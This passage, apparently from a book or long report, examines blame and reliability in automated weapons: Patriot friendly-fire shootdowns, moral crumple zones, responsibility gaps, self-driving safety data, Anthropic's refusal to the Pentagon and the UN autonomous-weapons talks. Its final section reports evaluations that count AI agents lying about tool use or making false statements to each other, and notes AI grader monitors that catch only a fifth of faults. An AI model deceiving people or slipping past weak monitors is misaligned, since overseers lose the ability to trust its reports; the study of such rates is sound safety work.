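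John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, gives another version in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In his account, radar interference had created a false missile track. An officer who wanted to prepare for a shot ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

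In Central Command's version, people decided to fire at something they had misidentified. In Hawley's, an officer set off a launch without meaning to. An analyst could record either as "human error", but the remedy for the first is better identification, and the remedy for the second is a switch that does what its user expects.

### How the investigators divided the blame

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the shootdowns, and Hawley describes the results in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, also reviewed the Patriot's performance. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports Central Command's finding on the Tornado.

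| Account | Crew | Equipment | Doctrine and planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central Command, on the Tornado | No negligence | The aircraft's identification equipment failed | The crew followed existing procedures |
| RAF board, on the Tornado | Followed the rules of engagement | That equipment failed, and the missile criteria were too broad | Rules, training, aircraft routes and poor communications contributed |
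| Defense Science Board, on both | Trained to trust the software | The identification system performed very poorly | Largely automatic operation did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft |
| Hawley, on both | Did what the Army had trained them to do | Tests had already revealed classification errors | The Army trusted automation and taught rote drills |

Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, and the dead pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not want any.

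The Patriot's failure rate depends on the denominator, and a programme office could choose whichever of several correct figures it liked. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged their missile defence "a substantial success". But two of the 11 engagements by American units (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, a rate that the general who called in Hawley's laboratory considered unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a pilot's chance of being shot down by a Patriot was about one in 20,000 per flight.

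Hawley treats the hardware and crew as one system, which was not reliable enough at telling aircraft from missiles. Operational tests had shown the problem, but developers did not fully fix it, and operators' training did not cover it. This is the best use of the component view, because it traces the failure beyond the people at the console to decisions that others had made years earlier. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Officials claimed to have "positive human control" when they had little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

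### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology's reputation. Her argument has roughly four premises:

1. Designers, managers, regulators and operators share control of an automated system.
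2. The operator often has little information or time when something goes wrong.
3. Journalists and official investigators tend to concentrate on the person nearest the accident.
4. Certification can treat the automation as working properly so long as it hands control back as specified.

It follows that operators can take the blame for accidents they only partly controlled.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when the aircraft needed to descend to recover from a stall. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. Because the autopilot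 had disconnected as designed, under its certification only the pilot could be said to have malfunctioned.

Elish describes a tendency, and she gives the Therac-25 radiation machine as a counterexample. It gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and by the time the press reported the overdoses, investigators had traced the fault to the machine's software. The Patriot case only partly fits her argument. The Army board wanted to reprimand an officer, but Central Command blamed the Tornado's equipment and punished nobody.

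The operator in a crumple zone may also have done something wrong. In the 2018 Uber crash, the test car's software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. The safety driver had reportedly been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame for her inattention, but Uber had given her a job that people tend to do badly, according to decades of research.

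### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Elish worries about blame landing on the wrong person. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who is not the Sparrow who writes about weapons testing with Tate, worries that it could land on nobody. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It made no targeting error and had reasons for what it did, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. The argument runs:

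1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. We owe this even to our enemies, or else we treat them "like vermin".
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could not predict or control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
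5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough independence to escape a commander's control but not enough to answer for what they do. He argues that if an army simply declared the commander responsible, it would sometimes punish officers for acts they had no control over, shifting the injustice from the victims to the officers.

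Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He accepts that a commander can be held responsible for a weapon that sometimes hits the wrong target, as artillery does, so on his view the truck-hunting drone creates no responsibility gap when it mistakes a farm truck for an army one. A gap arises only when a machine's choices are its own in some stronger sense, and it is hard to say when that would be.

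### Commanders, contractors and the error rate

Several philosophers think existing institutions can fill the responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the machines do. A grieving family would then know who was responsible. Sparrow's objection to punishing people for what they could not control still applies, although an officer who volunteers has less to complain about than one whom the army picks afterwards.

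Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, criticize the comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed. Giving a weapon to a child or a machine that lacks the competence to use it is negligent. This seems right to the extent that the commander could foresee the danger. A commander can be responsible for the decision to send a drone without controlling each attack.

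Simpson and Müller then divide responsibility as societies do for bridges. Public authorities set how reliable the weapon must be, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it within its limits. Anyone who fails at their part is to blame for the deaths that result. Someone can also owe compensation without being at fault, as a drug company may for a rare side effect of a useful drug.

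American procurement law weakens the engineers' share of responsibility. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence against claims over design defects. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Meeting the specification can therefore protect the contractor even when the specification was bad. The officials who approved it are also hard to sue, because US law largely bars claims arising from combat.

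Simpson and Müller also acknowledge that their view leaves a gap in responsibility. If morality permits a weapon to kill one non-combatant for every 100 combatants it attacks, nobody is to blame for deaths within that limit. They call the required reliability a "normative concept" because it depends on how much risk people may impose on others. On their account, the person who chooses the error rate carries much of the responsibility that Sparrow was looking for. The "acceptable" level in the Pentagon's directive is unpublished, so a victim's family could not find out what that person had decided.

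### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who later worked on Lockheed Martin's ethics scores, argues that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It feels no fear or anger, and it can quickly combine information from many sensors. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians. Simpson and Müller summarise the position as the claim that deploying such robots is justified if fewer people die than when humans fight.

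Testing this requires comparing humans and machines on the same task, in the same conditions, and with the same method of counting errors, all three of which are difficult to achieve.

- **Task.** A drone that attacks trucks in open desert has an easier job than soldiers searching houses, so its lower error rate would prove little. Sometimes no human can do the job at all. Hawley points out that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for direct human control, so the alternative to automation there is no defence.
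- **Conditions.** Arkin's frightened soldier is the wrong comparison for a drone if the army could use a remote pilot instead. The pilot is already out of danger, so the robot gains nothing from its lack of self-preservation.
- **Errors.** If investigators count a soldier's revenge killing as a crime but leave out a machine's killing of the same person because its commander ordered it, the machine will look better than it is. They should also count the unlawful orders that soldiers refuse, since a machine might carry them out.

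The number of attacks matters too, as it does with duds. Drones that err half as often per attack as soldiers, but are cheap enough to make four times as many attacks, would make twice as many wrongful ones.

Experiments can do part of this work. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without software that labels what is on the screen. In fairly simple situations, the software made no significant difference. The experiment held the task constant, but it tested an aid to human judgement, so it is not evidence about machines that decide alone. Arkin's claim needs similar trials for harder cases, such as a wounded soldier reaching for something.

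Simpson and Müller would permit an autonomous weapon if it exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force and its makers have reduced that risk as far as technology allows. The second condition rules out a weapon that improves on a bad human record when a better one is available. Even if a weapon does better than humans in a fair comparison, Sparrow would ask who is responsible for the deaths. The comparison also doesn't address Sparrow's later objection that using these weapons disrespects the people they attack, an objection that *Robots and Respect* (2016) disputes.

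Comparing the machine with human soldiers is more decisive when the machine does worse. If it kills more civilians than soldiers would in the same battle, hardly anyone on either side of this debate has a reason to allow it.

### Safer than a human driver

The self-driving car industry uses the same argument, with much better data. Police reports and insurance claims show how often human drivers crash, and companies can compare their cars with people driving in the same cities.

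In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published results for 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers, the cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury, and about 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees chose the benchmarks and did the analysis, but the differences are too big for small changes in method to remove. These differences are strong evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers on those roads.

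The evidence about deaths was much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would have shown little.

Elish describes Google's earlier self-driving tests, in which the company blamed human drivers for nearly all the accidents. Many were rear-end collisions. The cars may have braked or hesitated in ways that drivers behind them did not expect, so some crashes counted as "human error" could have involved a fault in how the cars drove.

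Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a better average is not enough to make a car acceptably safe. One reason is that the average can hide who bears the risk. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with an example involving 20 million people, which they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
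| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |

Policy F saves the most lives, but it makes one million people five times as likely to die as before. If those people were children or wheelchair users, a car company could not justify the policy to them by citing the total number of lives saved. Waymo's pedestrian figures suggest that its cars have not shifted risk onto pedestrians as a group, but a problem for a smaller group might not show up in those figures.

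Koopman's other objection concerns negligence. A human driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't escape liability by pointing to 20 years without an accident. Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose that courts hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver, and hold the manufacturer responsible for breaches. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. The company reported no injuries, so an injury rate would not have shown the problem. A police officer would have ticketed a human driver for the same violation.

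This proposal would also close much of Sparrow's responsibility gap on the roads, because a court could judge the driving without deciding whether the computer had a mind. It would be harder to apply in war, because a person harmed by a foreign drone may have no court to go to, whereas an injured pedestrian can sue in the city where the accident happened.

### Finding causes without blame

The engineers are right that searching for someone to punish can stop an investigation too early. International aviation rules make preventing accidents the sole purpose of an accident investigation and leave blame to other proceedings. People are more willing to describe their mistakes when what they say won't be used to punish them.

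The Tornado inquiry shows the value of this. According to the Ministry of Defence, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended changing the aircraft so that the cockpit warning came on for every kind of identification failure. He also wanted every crew to check after take-off that the identification equipment was responding. Punishing the Patriot crew would have achieved neither. The standby order issued after the first shootdown added a human check but did not address the automatic mode that had contributed to it, and by Hawley's account the order helped cause the second shootdown.

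But finding a cause doesn't ensure that anyone removes it. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the military had never properly fixed its identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* recounts how a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both aircrew ejected safely.

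Hawley warned the Patriot's developers about its automatic mode in 1992, but the warning had no effect. An operator who makes an honest mistake in one minute has a good claim to be spared punishment, and a much stronger one than the officials who had 11 years to act on that warning.

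## The argument that AI is not yet reliable enough for weapons

Hawley opposed running the Patriot automatically in a sky full of friendly planes because he thought it was too bad at telling aircraft from missiles, not because he objected to automation as such. Engineers could in principle fix that fault. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a similar reason for refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Such faults are a good reason to keep a weapon out of service now, but the case becomes much weaker once somebody fixes them.

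### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon already used Claude widely, including on classified networks, when it demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for keeping each restriction.

Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he fears that powerful AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He does not complain about mistakes in that picture, and a more accurate model would make the problem worse.

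He wrote that today's frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He supports partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thinks fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

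Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight, nobody can rely on these weapons to exercise the critical judgment of professional troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". He tied the concern about judgment to a lack of oversight, which people could supply, rather than claiming that machines will never have such judgment. A low failure rate would not be enough to meet these conditions, because a model that almost never picks the wrong target could still lack a dependable way to call off an attack, or a rule about who may launch one.

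The weapons restriction was also narrow. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", which leaves out software that recommends targets to people. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 strike targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds. If the models are not reliable enough to choose targets alone, safety depended on how many people checked the targets and how carefully.

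### Who decides what is reliable enough

Amodei gave no figure for "enough", just as the Pentagon's directive gives none for "acceptable". Readers know who made the judgement and roughly why, but they cannot tell whether a later model meets the standard.

According to Amodei, the Pentagon will contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use". He agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for weapons helps him refuse that use without contradicting this, just as a tyre maker can print a maximum speed on its tyres without claiming to decide where people drive. His refusal to allow surveillance is harder to present this way, because it is a judgement about what the government ought to do.

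The government can fairly reply that the supplier of one component doesn't get to decide whether the whole system is used. The Pentagon tests its own weapons and answers to elected officials, and a company that decides when a weapon is good enough has a veto that voters didn't give it. But the people who built a model usually know its faults best, and the Pentagon had ordered deep cuts to its own test office nine months earlier.

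The word "lawful" sets only a minimum for how reliable a weapon must be. The law of war forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, so a wildly erratic weapon is illegal whatever the contract allows. But a weapon can meet that minimum and still make more mistakes than a careful engineer would accept. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about who decides whether a lawful weapon is reliable enough.

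The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as it had threatened to. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes two conflicting rulings. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law, because the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

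Neither ruling is based on how often Claude would pick the wrong target. The government's argument in the appeals case was closer to a reliability objection, with the supplier as the component that might fail.

### When the threshold is met

Let p be the probability that an attack is wrongful, and p* the highest rate that the objector will accept. The reliability argument is then short:

1. Using the weapon is wrong if p is greater than p*.
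2. Today p is greater than p*.
3. So using the weapon today is wrong.

This argument gives no reason to object to a weapon whose p is below the threshold p*. Someone with no other premise therefore has no objection left once testers show that the weapon meets the threshold. Such an objection is *contingent* because it depends on facts that engineers could change, whereas a *categorical* objection holds whatever the test results are.

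Suppose the truck-hunting drone makes one wrongful strike in 200 and its critics would accept one in 2,000. If a new model makes one in 3,000, their objection no longer applies, although the drone still hunts the same people for the same commander. Showing that the drone meets the critics' limit may take a long time. By the rule of three, testers would need about 6,000 trial attacks without a wrongful strike to show it with 95 per cent confidence, and they would have to repeat many of these trials after each retraining.

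Some objections even get stronger as the weapon improves.

| Objection | Effect of a perfect test record |
| --- | --- |
| The weapon attacks civilians by mistake | Removes it, for conditions like those in the tests |
| It cannot recognise surrender | Removes it, if the trials included people surrendering |
| Nobody answers for the harm | Leaves it for lawyers and commanders to resolve |
| Killing by machine denies human dignity | Leaves it untouched |
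| Dependable weapons make wars easier to start | Strengthens it |
| A ruler could use them against the public | Strengthens it, since the machines would never refuse an order |

A contingent objection can still be correct and urgent, and the person who makes it may have other objections too. Someone who refuses a lift because the driver is drunk has not promised to accept one when the driver is sober. But Amodei goes further by offering research that would help remove the grounds for his main objection. Someone who thinks no machine should choose whom to kill would have no reason to make that offer.

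### Killing by machine and human dignity

The best-known categorical objection is the one about dignity, which the ICRC has also raised. Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can legitimately delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process. Christof Heyns, who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made a similar case. Roughly, the argument runs:

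1. Killing a person, even lawfully in war, requires somebody to recognise that a human life is at stake and to judge that there is sufficient reason to take it.
2. A machine can match a body to a target profile, but it cannot understand what a life is worth.
3. A person whom a machine selects and kills therefore dies as an object that fitted a profile.
4. This wrongs the victim, even if a conscientious soldier would have killed the same person.

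Suppose the drone now targets soldiers and carries out 10,000 strikes without hitting a civilian or anyone trying to surrender. Its measured failure rate is zero, but the dignity objection still applies to every death.

Several philosophers reject Robert Sparrow's objection that autonomous weapons disrespect the people they target. In *Robots and Respect*, their 2016 reply to Sparrow, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that there is no real moral difference in this respect between autonomous weapons and those that armies already use. An artillery shell cannot recognise anyone's humanity, and the gunners may not know who is in the trench. Jenkins and Purves add that if sending machines would kill fewer civilians than sending soldiers, respect for people seems to favour the machines.

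A defender can answer that a gunner decided to fire at that place and could have refused. This helps a little, but the commander who launches a drone also decides and could refuse. The defender then has to explain why the decision must be about a particular victim and, if so, why shelling a trench is acceptable. The defender could also conclude that much of existing warfare offends dignity. That position is consistent, but few generals will accept it.

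The comparison with casualties is harder to answer. A villager might reasonably prefer a war in which machines kill 50 soldiers and no civilians to one in which people kill the same soldiers and ten civilians. Someone who holds the dignity view has to say either that the wrong done to the soldiers outweighs the ten civilian lives, or that the wrong is real but the lives outweigh it. The second answer makes dignity a reason against these weapons but no longer an absolute bar.

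Jenkins and Purves also argued, with Bradley Strawser in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), that even a machine whose decisions matched or improved on a good soldier's could not make them for the right reasons, so its decisions would be morally deficient in one respect. No test of behaviour could answer that objection either, because it applies even when the machine behaves at least as well as a good soldier.

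Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons can offend human dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do so too. Because "dignity" also has several meanings, she advises campaigners not to rely on it alone.

### Wood's case against a blanket ban

Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that unreliability cannot support a general conclusion about autonomous weapons, because no weapon has a single level of reliability.

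Wood starts with a rifle that works well in a temperate forest but may jam more in a swamp and more still in a sandy desert. A marine who keeps sand out of the breech will have fewer jams than a novice. Wood then argues that a weapon is not reliable for a user who cannot predict it, and that some people predict a given system much better than others do, just as owners predict their own dogs better than strangers do. The useful question is therefore whether a particular user can rely on the weapon for a particular task.

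How well a single robotic rifleman works will also depend on the skill of its crew, which Wood expects to include at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist. Wood therefore rejects a direct comparison between machine and human reliability, and would instead compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones.

Some apparent failures are misuse. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a commander fires one where both are present and it destroys the civilian transmitter, Wood says the missile behaved predictably and the user was negligent. This judgment at least identifies somebody to hold responsible, although it could turn the user into Elish's crumple zone if the maker never explained the limitation.

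Wood is right that a blanket claim of unreliability is easy to refute. "Autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use" means they are too unreliable for every task, user and place, so one good counterexample defeats it. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water is probably enough.

Wood's own counterexample is weaker. Wood suggests that an army could send a fully autonomous system to clear an enemy trench, within a limited area and time, since gunners who shell a trench make no further judgements either. But infantry can also clear a trench, and they have to accept a surrender. A machine that moves through the trench with a camera will meet wounded and surrendering men at close range, as infantry do. Whether it performs acceptably depends on whether it replaces the gunners or the infantry.

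A treaty ban also does not depend on the blanket claim that AI is too unreliable for weapons. King and colleagues measured the M85's failure rate and still advised against writing a rate into the cluster munitions treaty. Governments may ban a whole class of weapon because they do not trust each other to keep to the safe uses, or cannot check whether they do. To argue from AI's reliability in some contexts that there should be no ban, Wood must also assume that armies will keep to those contexts under pressure. Keeping to them is harder with an autonomous weapon because its user does not know exactly where and when it will strike.

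Wood's argument also counts against the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". To meet that demand, a supplier would have to clear its model for every legal task, user and place at once, which would require a general reliability that Wood says does not exist. A supplier that cannot see how a customer will use its model therefore has a reason to refuse general permission, even if the model would be reliable enough for some uses. The same reasoning would favour permitting particular uses one at a time, as Tate's staged licences do.

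Wood sets other moral constraints aside in a footnote, so the argument does not refute the dignity objection. It also does not refute claims limited to a particular task and user, such as the claim that no current model is reliable enough when a crew with a week's training uses it to hunt soldiers in a town.

### Why opponents argue from reliability

Many people who object to autonomous weapons on principle also argue that they are not reliable enough. Wood lists Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and Robert Sparrow among the critics who raise problems of distinction. Sparrow thinks these weapons disrespect the people they attack, but he also wrote a paper on whether they could recognise surrender.

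People most likely make the reliability argument because it wins allies. A pacifist, a military lawyer and a general who finds talk of dignity sentimental can all agree that a drone that confuses buses with trucks should not fly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same result for different reasons without debating those reasons. Engineers can make the argument without claiming expertise in ethics. The argument also shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer, who has to produce test results.

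Public opinion gives campaigners another motive for making this argument. In survey experiments published in 2016, Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect US forces. Many people who oppose the weapons in a poll may therefore have no objection in principle.

The alliance depends on the weapons' faults. When a new model stops confusing buses with trucks, the general leaves the alliance. The remaining objectors, who have spent years telling the public that such errors were the problem, may then seem to be inventing new reasons. Sharkey's advice to use several kinds of objection reduces this risk, as long as campaigners make the categorical objections while the weapons are still unreliable.

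### What the UN talks kept and cut

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. Because the treaty covers indiscriminate effects, arguments about hitting the wrong people are clearly relevant to the talks.

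The delegates have also tried to describe the human role, and spent much of 2025 on the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The phrase combines "control", which campaigners prefer, with "judgment", which the Pentagon prefers. Like Wood, it makes the requirement depend on context.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a report with elements for a future instrument. It covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The final wording requires only that they be "operating together", so the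 system could be a loose network in which different sensors and programs find, check and attack each target.

This makes reliability harder to define, let alone test. If four components each work 99 times in 100 and fail independently, the chain works about 96 times in 100. But testers can calculate that figure only if they know which components will be in the chain, and Sari warns that it may be impossible to know this in advance.

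According to NV, American and Russian diplomats, with around ten lawyers on each side, spent about 15 hours cutting the text behind closed doors. They removed requirements that the weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, that users take ethical considerations into account, and that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The account comes from three people familiar with the talks and documents reviewed by The Washington Post. The US State Department and Russia's Foreign Ministry did not respond to the newspaper.

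These cuts count against the criticism that reliability language only makes weapons respectable. If the words had imposed no constraint, two military powers would have had little reason to remove them. The lawyers may have thought the terms were too vague for an international text, or that existing law was sufficient. But the Pentagon's own directive requires reliability thresholds, so the United States seems to have been avoiding an obligation to other countries to meet a standard it had already accepted at home.

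Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the weakened report was still a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The convention's members met in November to decide whether to begin them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed:

| Stage | Proposed task |
| --- | --- |
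| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating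 one.

Outside the conference room, the language was more often moral. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". After the conference, the ICRC repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". A red line is categorical, but the demand for "meaningful" control can be read as either categorical or dependent on reliability, since a government could argue that a more reliable weapon needs less control.

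### The American and Chinese statements

The United States and China made their own statements about human control in the same months. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the written results of a September summit in Washington, including a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Nothing on the list concerns autonomous weapons.

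After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

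The two halves of Bessent's sentence have different scopes. A single drone strike is a military decision, but hardly a major military action. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a commander who sends out 500 truck-hunting drones in the morning has been involved in everything they attack that day. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

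Taken literally, the word "always" makes this a categorical commitment, because no improvement in the technology would release either country from it. The reliability clause that American and Russian diplomats cut from the UN text was contingent on the technology, but it would have required more of a weapon's designers. Under Bessent's wording, a drone that attacks the wrong truck one time in ten is as acceptable as one that never does, as long as a human launched it.

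## Misalignment measured as a failure rate

Amodei's description of frontier models as "not reliable enough" for weapons could refer to two different faults. A model may try to do what its developers intend and fail, or it may consistently pursue something they never intended. AI researchers call the second fault misalignment. They often measure it the way a tester measures misfires, by dividing the number of bad outcomes by the number of attempts, and the resulting rate can include both faults.

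### How an evaluation produces a rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company forecasts the misbehaviour of a model it has not yet released. The full method is in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Researchers sample past conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a user's message.
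2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. A second AI model, the grader, decides whether the reply fits a written description of some misbehaviour.
4. The researchers divide the number of flagged replies by the total.
5. After the release, they repeat the measurement on real conversations and compare the two rates.

The project covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about tool use. OpenAI drew up the list, but the paper prints it in an appendix, so readers can check it for omissions. The question of what counts as misbehaviour is therefore absorbed rather than hidden.

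Smaller choices, such as where to set a scoring cut-off, are easier to miss. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark paper, scores each response for coherence and alignment. By default, it excludes responses that score below 50 for coherence and counts the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment. The paper acknowledges that these cut-offs are design choices and that the reported rate depends on both. Raising the alignment cut-off to 40 would count more of the same model's responses as misaligned.

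The grader also makes mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI graders that check customer-service agents, and found that they caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present. A standard formula corrects a reported rate for such errors:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. If a grader catches one bad reply in five and never flags a good one, a reported rate of 10 per cent means a true rate of 50 per cent. A reported rate of zero from such a grader puts no useful limit on the true rate.

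Even with a good grader, the rate needs a confidence interval. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails that AI agents sent each other in simulated business dealings. The grader classed 12.6 per cent as misaligned, mostly for false statements of fact, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.9 to 16.6 per cent. If every email were an independent trial, the interval would run only from about 11.3 to 13.9 per cent. The reported interval is presumably wider because the emails came from just 20 simulations, and one lie in a negotiation tends to lead to another.

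### One harmful act in 10,000

A failure rate that looks tiny in a test report can mean a lot of harm in use. Suppose a model does something harmful in one interaction in 10,000, and people use it 100 million times a day. That would result in 10,000 harmful interactions a day, or about one every nine seconds. A person who uses the model 20 times a day would have a 52 per cent chance of experiencing at least one within a year. Yet a test of 1,000 interactions would have about a 90 per cent chance of including none.

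The table shows how much testing lower rates would require, using the rule of three.

| True rate | Harmful acts a day | Clean test interactions needed to show a rate this low (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 500 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 30 million |

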